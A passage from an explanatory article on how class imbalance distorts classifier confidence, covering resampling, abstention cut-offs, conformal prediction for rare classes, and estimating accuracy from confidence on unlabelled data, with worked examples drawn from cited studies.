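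Carriero and colleagues also tried to correct the confidences by adding a constant to every logit, which is the prior correction for two classes, but this did not always work. The formula assumes that rebalancing changes only the class proportions and that the model learns the same likelihood ratios as it would without rebalancing. A flexible model can memorise repeated items, and SMOTE's artificial points are distributed slightly differently from real ones, so the ratios may be wrong.

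Even so, correcting is usually better than doing nothing. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* (Piccininni et al., 2024) proposed a correction of this kind and tested it on simulated data and a large stroke trial. Models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated, and the corrected versions generally did better.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies and adds a benchmark comparing SMOTE with no resampling on 636 combinations of dataset and learning method. SMOTE made predicted probabilities less accurate in 470 of them, as measured by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. It improved a measure based on recall for both classes in 83.5% of the combinations, but improved AUROC in only 49.7%, about what chance would give.

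They also report that *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found consistently worse calibration and no systematic gain in ranking across ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. Most of this evidence comes from tables of measurements with two classes, so it is a weaker guide to images or text. The problem is also easy to overlook, because none of the 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues audited had measured calibration.

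Another danger is rebalancing the classes before setting aside the test data, which Intharah and colleagues estimate happens in 37% of published applications. The test set then contains copies of rare training items, or points interpolated from them. The model classifies these easily, so its confidence and accuracy on the rare class are higher in testing than they will be in use.

### Underconfident or overconfident?

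Other studies report the opposite problem. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, write that models are often underconfident on examples from a small class and overconfident on those from a large one. They looked for wrong labels in training data by finding examples whose given label got a low score. In a toy dataset, one class had 10% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. The ten examples that looked most suspicious all came from the small class, so a user who discarded them would have lost rare examples and kept the mislabelled common ones.

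Chibane and colleagues group examples by label, which can make even a perfectly calibrated classifier look wrong, as with the content-moderation results. In the bell-curve example with 1% complaints, 51% of the true complaints get a complaint score below 0.5 because their evidence isn't strong enough to overcome the base rate. But grouping by label may not fully explain the toy result. After Chibane and colleagues recalibrated the model, the suspicious examples came from both classes, which suggests that some of the original underconfidence was a real error.

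A test set with the wrong class proportions can also make rare-class scores look too low. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) studied TabPFN, a network that classifies new items by comparing them with a set of labelled examples, without further training. The rare class made up 5% to 30% of those examples but half of every test set. The scores were biased towards the common class, and this bias grew as the rare class became rarer.

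This is what the prior correction predicts for a model that has learned its base rate correctly. If 10% of the training examples are rare, a rare-class score of 0.1 means that the evidence favours neither class. In a balanced test set, an item with that score has an even chance of being rare, so 0.1 looks far too low. The best remedy was to label an item "rare" whenever its score exceeded the class's share of the training examples, which amounts to the same correction. This raised the average recall of the two classes from 71% to 79%. Because McDowell and colleagues tested only on balanced data, their results cannot show whether the scores would be wrong at the original base rate.

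The same mismatch can appear after a classifier goes into use. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness? (2026)* reports that when the base rate changed, probabilities fitted to the old rate became biased under every training method tested. If the base rate changes by different amounts in different groups of people, the bias also differs between those groups.

Overfitting distorts confidence in another way. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analyse simple classifiers whose data have many features for each training example. Such a classifier can often draw a boundary that puts every training example on the correct side. Theirs choose the boundary with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples.

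On new items, the logits of each class follow a bell curve, and the curves overlap. On training items, each curve has its tail cut off, because fitting pushes every item that would have fallen inside the margin or on the wrong side out to the edge of the margin. Fitting can push items only by a limited total amount, and moving the few rare items uses little of it, so fitting distorts the rare class most. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, fitting pushed more than half of the rare training items to the edge of the margin. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in data on cells, photographs and film reviews.

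New rare items get no such push, so many of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary. In further simulations without rebalancing, the error rate on new rare items approached 100% as the class became rarer, while the rate on common items approached zero. Such a model would appear to have learned the rare class perfectly if it were scored on its training data.

Lyu and colleagues also found that probabilities on new data became more inflated as the class became rarer. But in these tests they had moved the boundary to where it would be at a base rate of 50%, so that both classes had the same error rate. By the earlier arithmetic, this move alone would inflate rare-class probabilities, so the result probably reflects both the moved boundary and overfitting.

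The findings conflict much less once the settings are separated:

| Setting | Scores for the rare class |
|---|---|
| Ample training data, same base rate in training and use | Often low, but correct |
| Training on rebalanced data, use at the real base rate | Too high |
| Training at a low base rate, testing on balanced data | Too low for the test set |
| Scores grouped by true class instead of predicted class | Look too low even with perfect calibration |
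| Few rare examples, many features, scores from training data | Too high |

A reader told that a model is underconfident about a rare class should therefore check the class's proportion in the training and test data, and how the study grouped the predictions. Several effects can also combine. If a developer rebalances the training data and tests on balanced data too, the scores may look well calibrated in the test but be far too high in use.

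### Rare items with a common label

All these distortions affect the scores of items that got the rare label, but the share for a class also ignores every rare item that got a different label. The earlier example had 900 common labels and 100 rare ones, with high-confidence shares of 90% and 25%. Suppose someone now finds the true classes:

| | Labelled rare | Labelled common | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
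| Truly rare | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Truly common | 30 | 840 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision for the rare label is 70%, so most of these labels are right even though only 25% reach a confidence of 0.9. The classifier found 70 of the 130 rare items, a recall of 54%. The share of rare labels reaching 0.9 would still be 25% whether the classifier had missed no rare items or 600.

The common label has a precision of 840 out of 900, or 93%, which looks reassuring. Yet the 60 errors that barely dent it are almost half of the rare class. Even with perfect calibration, a mean confidence of 0.93 would show only that about 60 of the 900 are wrong, not which ones. (The same reasoning can give estimates of performance for each class without true labels, on conditions that a later section explains.)

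*Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in medical records. The paper's system reads short diagnoses in Russian and assigns codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. A random forest first predicts the letter at the start of the code, which stands for a broad group of conditions. It was trained on 8,552 diagnoses, most of them under a few letters, and predicted the correct letter for 77.5% of 1,511 test diagnoses.

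The forest predicted frequent letters more often than they occurred and rare letters less often. Recall rose strongly with the number of examples of a letter, while precision depended on it much less. When the forest got a rare letter wrong, it often chose a frequent one. A clinic that checked only the diagnoses labelled with a rare letter would find them nearly as reliable as the rest, but would miss the patients whose rare condition the forest had labelled with a frequent letter.

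Kopanichuk and colleagues then added a large language model to choose among possible codes in uncertain cases. This raised the accuracy of the full code category from 74.3% to 83.2%, but they report that the problem with rare classes remained. They also left out letters with fewer than four examples, so their figures do not cover the rarest conditions.

Finding missed rare items requires checking some of the common labels. In the 1,000-item example, a random sample of 100 common labels would contain six or seven rare items. In the company's post, where 40 complaints are spread among 9,880 routine labels, a random sample of 250 would contain about one. Checking the least confident labels first is usually more efficient, but 32 of those 40 complaints had a confidence of at least 0.9.

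### What ten items can show

Even an accurate count says little about a class with very few items. If 9 out of 10 rare labels reach the cut-off, the share for those ten is exactly 90%. A user usually wants to know the share among future labels of the same kind, and ten items give only a rough estimate of it. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty for an observed fraction f of n items:

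[f + z²/2n ± z · √( f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n² )] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Here "95% confidence" has its statistical meaning and is unrelated to the classifier's scores. For 9 out of 10, the interval runs from 60% to 98%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, f ± 1.96 · √( f(1 − f)/n ), gives 71% to 109%, but a proportion can't exceed 100%.

| Observed | Fraction | 95% interval |
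|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| 25 of 100 | 25% | 18% to 34% |

The gap between 90% and 25% in the example is therefore much too large to be due to chance. But in a class with only ten labels a month, the share can rise from 70% to 90% when two labels cross the cut-off.

The same caution applies to precision. If someone checks ten rare labels and finds no errors, up to about a quarter of such labels could still be wrong, at the one-sided 95% confidence level. This is because the chance of ten correct labels in a row is (1 − e)¹⁰ for an error rate of e, which equals 5% when e is 26%. Bringing the upper limit on the error rate below 5% takes 59 labels without an error, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

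Chance also inflates the measured calibration error of small groups. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every label a confidence of 0.9, its measured accuracy will differ from 0.9 by about 0.008 on average for a class with 1,000 labels and by about 0.07 for a class with ten. The smaller class will therefore appear to have about nine times the calibration error of the larger one.

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries (2026)* calls this "folding" and warns that it can distort comparisons between groups of patients. In one comparison, the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest. The paper tests ways to remove the bias. This matters because small groups may also be truly miscalibrated, and the raw figures don't separate real miscalibration from the bias.

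### High confidence in a rare class

A rare class can have high confidence. The wildlife detector in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* had 2,391 labelled examples of red foxes, but only 274 of curlew chicks and 151 of calibration poles, which researchers put in view of a camera to measure distances. When its developers ran the finished model on all 48,165 labelled examples, the mean confidence was 0.97 for the chicks and 0.95 for the poles. But about 80% of those examples had been used for training, and Lyu and colleagues would expect a small class to have inflated scores on training examples.

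The results on the test images avoid that problem. The lowest confidence was 0.909 for chicks and 0.915 for poles, so the high-confidence share at a cut-off of 0.9 was 100% for both classes. The lowest confidence was 0.712 for foxes and 0.338 for cats. A class with few test images has fewer chances to include a difficult one, so these results don't show that the model classifies chicks more reliably than cats.

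The test set contained 28 labelled chicks and 16 poles, but the table of confidence scores lists 33 and 18. If the table counts what the model detected, at least five chick detections and two pole detections were wrong, all with a confidence above 0.9. The difference could also be a mistake in the counts, and the confidence scores cannot show which explanation is right. Even if all 18 pole detections were right, the error rate could still be as high as 15% by the method above.

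A larger test set from the same sites and cameras would still not show how accurate the model is elsewhere. Earlier camera-trap models learned to associate a species with the vegetation and lighting of particular places. A small class is especially prone to this error because its examples may come from only a few places. If most of the chick photographs show the same few meadows, the model could score highly by recognising the meadows. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* cites an earlier model, trained on American images, that was only 81.8% accurate on Canadian images of the same species.

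Confidence may not fall enough to warn the user that an animal or object is unfamiliar. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) trained image classifiers on broad categories such as "dog" and tested them on breeds or species missing from the training data. Accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points, but mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16. On the largest dataset, one network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its mean confidence fell from 93% to 82%. Confidence dropped considerably further when the researchers blurred or otherwise damaged familiar images until accuracy had fallen by the same amount.

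Classifiers were most overconfident on new subtypes of categories that had few subtypes in the training data. When Su and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed, calibration error rose by 31 percentage points on new subtypes if each category had one subtype in training, and by 23 points if it had four. A new site is not the same as a new subtype, and the camera-trap model started from a pretrained network, which reduced the problem in one of their tests but did not remove it. Still, their results suggest that 274 photographs of chicks from many sites would be more useful than 274 from one, and that a mean confidence of 0.97 at a new site would be weak evidence of accuracy there until someone had checked a sample of the images.

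## What a confidence cut-off does to each class

Classification systems commonly respond to low confidence by abstaining, which means withholding the label and passing the item to a person. Many use the same cut-off for every class. Scores for a rare class tend to be lower, often for good reason, so a shared cut-off can affect the classes very differently.

### Coverage and error rate

Abstention has two basic measures. Coverage is the fraction of items that get a label, which is the overall high-confidence share S(t) under another name. Selective risk is the error rate among those items:

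error rate(t) = (wrong labels with confidence of at least t) / (items with confidence of at least t)

Raising t from 0 to 1 and plotting accuracy against coverage gives the accuracy–coverage curve. (A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate instead.)

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare this curve with an ideal one, on which every right label has a higher confidence than every wrong one. If a fraction a of all labels is right, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

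1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

In the earlier example with 1,000 items, 910 labels were right, so a is 0.91. At a cut-off of 0.9 the classifier labels 835 items, and with a perfect ranking, all of them would be right. If 803 are right, the accuracy is 96.2% and the gap is 3.8 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five causes: inherently ambiguous items, a model too simple for the task, confidence that ranks items badly, chance variation in small samples, and practical problems such as imperfect training or distribution shift. Recalibration does little to close the gaps because it mostly rescales confidence without reordering the items.

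Heng and Soh (2025) prove in *Know When to Abstain* that if confidence equals the chance of being right for each individual item, no other abstention score gives a lower error rate at the same coverage. This condition is stricter than overall calibration. The result applies when all errors count equally, so a company that considers a missed complaint worse than a false alarm needs a different rule.

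### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked on abstention for character recognition in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule as the optimal strategy when errors and abstentions have known costs. The rule is to accept a label if its expected error cost is no higher than the cost of review:

(1 − confidence) × cost of the error ≤ cost of review

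confidence ≥ 1 − (cost of review) / (cost of the error)

Suppose a review costs 0.2, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 5. A wrong "rare" label is a false alarm, so the cut-off for that label is 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8. A wrong "common" label is a miss, so its cut-off is 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96. If p is the probability that an item is rare, the classifier should label the item "rare" when p is at least 0.8, "common" when p is at most 0.04, and otherwise send it to a person.

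Without review, the best choice would be "rare" whenever p exceeds 1/6, since the expected costs 1 − p and 5p are equal at p = 1/6. Either label then costs 0.83 on average. If a review cost more than 0.83, no item would be worth reviewing.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the expected cost of reviewers' mistakes to the cost of review. If reviewers get 5% of items wrong, the total becomes 0.2 + 0.05 × (5p + 1 − p), and the cut-offs fall to about 0.63 for "rare" and 0.95 for "common".

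These cut-offs assume that the scores are calibrated for each class. The company's complaint labels were right only half the time, so their raw scores would need correcting first. The scores must also be fine-grained enough for the cut-offs. If a language model never gives a score above 0.95, a cut-off of 0.96 would send every common label to review.

### One cut-off for two classes

In the 1,000-item example, 130 items truly belonged to the rare class. At a cut-off of 0.9, 25 rare labels and 810 common ones had enough confidence to pass. The table compares this cut-off with the two from Chow's rule, using invented counts for each and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

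| | No abstention | 0.9 for both labels | 0.8 for "rare", 0.96 for "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items sent to review | 0 | 165 | 250 |
| Accuracy of the labels given | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Rare items labelled "rare" | 70 | 23 | 48 |
| Rare items labelled "common" | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Rare items sent to review | 0 | 77 | 67 |
| False alarms | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Total cost | 330 | 185 | 137 |

With the single cut-off, overall accuracy rises from 91% to 96%, but 77 of the 130 rare items get no label. Only 23 of the other 53 are labelled correctly, so accuracy on labelled rare items falls from 54% to 43%. The system with human review is still better than one with no cut-off, because reviewers catch the 77 unlabelled rare items. If the company discarded unlabelled items instead, it would find 23 rare items, compared with 70 without a cut-off.

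Using the two cut-offs from Chow's rule barely changes overall accuracy but halves the number of misses. The cut-offs accept more of the rare labels, where an error does little harm, and send more of the common ones for review. This requires 85 more reviews overall.

### When abstention widens gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in trained models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They chose five datasets in which a model can rely on a misleading cue. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. They grouped the examples by combination of class and cue and measured how accuracy in each group changed as the cut-off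 rose.

Overall accuracy improved on all five datasets. In the group with the lowest initial accuracy, the result varied:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell as the cut-off rose.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some cut-offs and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model labelled only half the items. The second-worst group improved from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

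To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a signed score. Its size is ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the confidence in a two-class problem, and its sign is positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. A cut-off τ on this scale removes every prediction between −τ and τ. The accuracy of the rest is

A(τ) = P(score ≥ τ) / [P(score ≥ τ) + P(score ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the signed scores in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different means. A cut-off of τ = 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88.

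| Mean signed score | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

The first group gains much more than the second, and the third gets worse because more of its confident predictions are wrong than right. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for distributions that are symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution bends downwards to the left of the mean. Bell curves have both properties. For such distributions, raising the cut-off never lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more, and never raises it otherwise.

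Accuracy on the rare items in the table above started at 54% and still fell. The theorem does not rule this out, because real distributions need not be symmetric. In two of the five datasets, the worst group started above 50% but had a longer tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at each cut-off but spreads them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group, so the gaps are not due only to that group's lower initial accuracy. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's error, largely solved the problem, and that group's accuracy then improved steadily as the cut-off rose. The method requires a record of every training example's group.

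Two later papers examine who is left without a label. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the disparities to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, applies one cut-off to all groups and reports the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-labelled group. Reporting the gap guards against being misled by a low error rate, which a group can have simply because the model withheld most of its labels. In the 1,000-item example, the model labelled 83.5% of all items at a cut-off of 0.9 but only 53 of the 130 rare items (41%), a gap of about 43 points. The 2026 paper leaves out a group's error rate if fewer than 25 of its images got a label.

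*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examines predictions of 25 clinical conditions. Rejecting the least confident cases often failed to improve AUROC and sometimes lowered it. The benefit was smallest for conditions whose under-represented class was worst calibrated, so a hospital could check that class's calibration before relying on a confidence cut-off. Part of the decline occurred because, at extreme cut-offs, the remaining cases came almost entirely from one class.

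*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that considers fairness as well as confidence when deciding whether to abstain. The system first checks whether a person belongs to a subgroup at risk of discrimination and whether similar people from a favoured group received better outcomes. It applies separate confidence cut-offs to predictions that pass and fail this check. Confident predictions that seem fair are kept, and uncertain ones that seem unfair are reversed. The system sends uncertain predictions that seem fair and confident ones that seem unfair to a human reviewer. Reversing a prediction is risky because in a calibrated two-class model even an uncertain label is more likely right than wrong. Reversal is easier to justify if the training labels themselves reflect discrimination.

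*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that abstaining on low confidence penalises small subgroups for having little data. Its method instead chooses predictions that are consistent with the broader groups these people belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out both possible predictions. More people in small groups then get a prediction, but it will be a poor one if they differ from the broader group.

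### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and others, replaces the single label with a set of labels. The user chooses an error level α, such as 0.1, and the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 1 − α. The method works with any classifier and does not require its scores to be calibrated. It does need labelled items that the model did not train on, called calibration items, and takes three steps:

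1. For each of the n calibration items, compute a score s = 1 − (the model's score for the true class). A high s means that the model gave the true class a low score.
2. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold q. With 99 items and α = 0.1, it is the 90th value.
3. For a new item, include every class whose score from the model is at least 1 − q.

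Suppose q is 0.8, so that a class needs a score of at least 0.2 to be included in the set. A letter with scores of 0.84 for routine, 0.11 for complaint and 0.04 for invoice gets the set {routine}. One with scores of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03 gets {routine, complaint}, and one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 gets all three. If q were 0.4, a class would need at least 0.6, so the second and third letters would get an empty set.

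The guarantee comes from ranking the values of s. If the new item comes from the same source as the 99 calibration items, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. The guarantee may not hold under distribution shift.

In conformal prediction, coverage means the fraction of items whose true class is in the set. The basic guarantee concerns all items together:

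P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

A stronger guarantee holds separately for each true class:

P(true class is in the set | true class is k) ≥ 1 − α, for every class k

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a 90% target, coverage was 89.8% overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. To guarantee the target coverage for each class, a user can calculate a separate threshold for each one, using only that class's calibration items. Researchers call this class-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction.

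### What one threshold does to a rare class

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) compared one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each class on four two-class molecular datasets. The model, a random forest, predicted whether a compound blocks a certain enzyme (BACE), passes from the blood into the brain (BBBP), triggers a stress response in cells (Tox21) or proved toxic in clinical trials (ClinTox). The target was 90%, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

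| Dataset | Rare class, share of compounds | Rare-class coverage, one threshold | Rare-class coverage, separate thresholds | Mean set size, one threshold | Mean set size, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| BBBP | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Tox21 | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| ClinTox | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

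The ClinTox figures are rough because each test set had only about 28 toxic compounds. On BBBP, rare-class coverage with one threshold was also low for two very different models, a network that takes the molecule's structure as input (63.3%) and a language model for chemical formulas (72.4%). Another way of scoring the calibration items raised this coverage only to 74.6%. Better-calibrated confidence would not necessarily help either, because with two classes, temperature scaling keeps the calibration scores in the same order and so changes none of the sets.

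The shortfall follows from how an average works. Let π_c and π_r be the fractions of items in the common and rare classes, and suppose overall coverage is exactly on target:

1 − α = π_c · cov_c + π_r · cov_r

Since π_c + π_r = 1, the left side also equals π_c(1 − α) + π_r(1 − α). Rearranging gives

(1 − α) − cov_r = (π_c / π_r) · [cov_c − (1 − α)]

When overall coverage is exactly 90%, the rare class's shortfall from 90% equals the common class's surplus times the ratio of class sizes. BBBP has 1,560 compounds in the common class and 479 in the rare class, a ratio of 3.26. Coverage of the common class was 98.1%, a surplus of 8.1 points, so rare-class coverage should be 26.4 points below 90%, or 63.6%. The measured value was 64.8%. Most of the difference arises because overall coverage was actually 90.2%, and repeating the calculation with that figure gives 64.5%.

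Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov present the identity as a way to predict the failure before training a model, but it requires the common class's coverage, which is known only after training. Class sizes alone give a worst case. The common class's coverage cannot exceed 100%, so it can be at most 10 points above the 90% target. Rare-class coverage can therefore be no lower than 78% for BACE, 57% for BBBP and 38% for Tox21. The Tox21 result of 38.9% is almost the worst possible. When the rare class makes up less than 10% of the items, as in ClinTox, a classifier can meet the target without covering any rare items.

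Singh and colleagues found the same failure on a wider range of data. Their benchmark covers seven kinds of model and 15 two-class datasets, including credit card fraud, truck repairs and mammography. With a 90% target, average coverage of the rare class was 30.5% with one threshold and 92.2% with a separate threshold for each class. Credit card defaults made up 22% of cases, and their coverage with one threshold was 57.7%, close to the worst case of 55%. Truck failures made up 1.7% of cases, and their coverage was 0.8%.

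### Who pays for separate thresholds

A prediction set with exactly one label can count as a decision, while an empty set or one with several labels goes to a person. On BBBP, with one threshold for all classes, 95% of compounds got a single label, and 89.7% of those labels were right. In the rare class, 84% of compounds got a single label, but only 58.4% of those labels were right. With a separate threshold for each class, 87% of the rare-class compounds got a single label, and 88.8% of those labels were right.

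Common compounds seem to have received both labels more often than rare ones, although Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov describe the larger sets as concentrated on the rare class. Their mean set size of 1.26 with two classes means that at least 26% of all compounds got both labels, while at most 13% of the rare compounds did. The threshold for the rare label has to be lenient to cover rare items that look common, so it also adds that label to many common items.

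This affects the paper's estimate of the savings, which scores a right decision at 1, a wrong one at −5 and a laboratory test at −0.5. For 1,000 rare compounds, separate thresholds raise the total by 1,557, from −1,337 to +220. But the calculation leaves out the common compounds, about 3,260 for every 1,000 rare ones. Coverage of the common compounds fell from 98.1% to 89.6%, which adds about 277 prediction sets without the true label. If these became wrong decisions, also scored at −5, they would cancel almost 1,400 of the gain, before counting the extra laboratory tests. Separate thresholds are therefore easier to justify when missing a rare item is much worse than a false alarm.

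Singh and colleagues assume that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Separate thresholds sent 38.3% of cases to review, compared with 12.5% for one threshold. With a review cost of 0.5, they report an average cost per case of 0.313 for a cost-aware version of the method and 0.510 for a classifier that chooses labels by cost but never abstains. Their summary table, however, gives 0.340 for that classifier and 0.143 for separate thresholds. The 0.143 cannot include reviews at 0.5, because reviewing 38.3% of cases would by itself cost 0.19 per case. Adding that cost gives 0.335, which is almost no saving. The coverage results are much more convincing than the cost results.

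Coverage of a class is also a poor guide to the precision of its label. Suppose the company sets a 90% target for both complaints and routine letters. Of its 9,900 routine letters, 990 could then have a set without "routine". If all of these sets were {complaint}, at most about 9% of the single "complaint" labels would be right, because there are only 100 real complaints. A user can avoid this by choosing a different α for each class, such as 0.1 for complaints and 0.001 for routine letters, but more sets will then contain both labels.

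### Classes with very few calibration examples

Separate thresholds need enough calibration items in every class. With α = 0.1 and eight items, step 2 gives position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight values. The threshold is then infinite, and every set includes the class. With nine items, the threshold is the highest of the nine values, so a single unusual item can determine it.

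The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. For a class with ten calibration items and a 90% target, Ding and colleagues calculate about an 11% chance that actual coverage is below 80%. The threshold in this case is the highest of the ten values, and the chance that all ten fall within the lowest 80% of the distribution is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. Across 1,000 such classes, about 107 would have coverage below 80%.

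Their remedy, clustered conformal prediction, uses part of the calibration data to describe how the score s is distributed in each class, groups classes with similar distributions, and calculates one threshold per group from the remaining data. If the distributions within a group differ by at most ε, measured by the largest vertical distance between their cumulative curves, coverage in each class is at least 1 − α − ε.

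The table gives results for ImageNet at a target of 90%. The class gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and the target, in percentage points.

| Calibration items per class | One threshold: gap, set size | Separate: gap, set size | Clustered: gap, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354.4 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
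| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

With ten items per class, separate thresholds do worse than one threshold on both measures. The class gap, which *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) also uses, rises as much for a class covered 99% of the time as for one covered 81% of the time when the target is 90%, so it can look poor even when few classes are neglected. Ding and colleagues recommend one threshold when most classes have fewer than ten items, clustering at around 20 to 75 items per class, and separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100. Singh and colleagues advise pooling or smoothing below 50 items.

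Clustering helps the rarest classes least, because a class with too few items to show how its scores are distributed gets the overall threshold, which already serves rare classes poorly. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also considers pooling by a known hierarchy of classes. A botanist could then group a rare orchid with other orchids without first collecting enough photographs to estimate its score distribution. However, the hierarchy might be a poor guide if the model recognises some orchids much less reliably than others.

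Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study datasets where a few classes are very common and most are rare. In Pl@ntNet-300K, a set of plant photographs covering 1,081 species, a single threshold for all species, with a 90% coverage target, produced sets of 1.57 species on average but left 421 species with coverage of 50% or less. With a separate threshold for each species, none had coverage that low, but the average set contained 780 species, too many for anyone to check.

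The first compromise divides the model's score for each species by the species' share of the training data, then applies one threshold, as before. If a photograph scores 0.6 for a species that makes up 5% of the data and 0.01 for one that makes up 0.01%, the ratios are 12 and 100, so the rarer species enters the set first. If the model's probabilities were perfect, this method would give the highest possible average coverage across species for a given set size. On Pl@ntNet, it reduced the number of poorly covered species from 421 to 180 and increased the average set size to only 2.57 species. A user can also multiply the ratios by chosen weights. Giving more weight to 33 at-risk species improved their coverage and made the sets only slightly larger.

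The second compromise takes a weighted average of the two kinds of threshold:

threshold for class k = w · (separate threshold for k) + (1 − w) · (shared threshold)

Reducing w from 1 to 0.99 shrank the average set from 780 species to 7.6. The change is so large because the model gives most rare species scores close to zero, so even a slightly stricter threshold excludes them. This method guarantees only 80% overall coverage when the target is 90%, although the measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

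The best balance depends on who uses the sets. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert who always recognises the right species if it is in the set, and a novice who picks one at random. The expert does best with separate thresholds, ignoring the effort of searching through 780 species. The novice would almost never pick the right species from a set that large, and does much better with the short sets from a shared threshold, with or without the adjustment for rarity.

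## Estimating accuracy from confidence on unlabelled data

Setting any of these cut-offs requires items labelled with their true class. Once a classifier is in use, such labels often arrive months late or not at all. The company's staff read 10,000 letters to check the classifier, but they can't do that every month. Several methods can estimate accuracy without labels for the new letters. They combine the classifier's confidence on each new letter with what is known from validation data, which are older labelled items that the model did not train on.

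### Mean confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence of the new predictions. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this estimate has no systematic error if the classifier is calibrated on the new data. Calibration means that a fraction c of the predictions with confidence c are right, so the mean confidence equals the fraction of all predictions that are right.

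Chance still makes one batch differ from another. If errors are independent, each prediction is like the toss of a coin that lands "right" with a probability of c. The number of right predictions in a batch then has a standard deviation of

√( Σ c(1 − c) )

Suppose 400 of 500 new letters have a confidence of 0.98 and the other 100 have 0.6. The expected number of correct labels is 392 + 60 = 452, or 90.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 letters. In 95% of such batches, accuracy should be between about 88% and 93%. Kivimäki and colleagues calculate these intervals exactly. In simulated data with calibrated scores, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in roughly 95% of batches.

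The interval allows for chance but not for miscalibration. If only 90% of the 400 most confident labels were right, accuracy would be 84%, well outside the interval, and the scores alone would not show the error.

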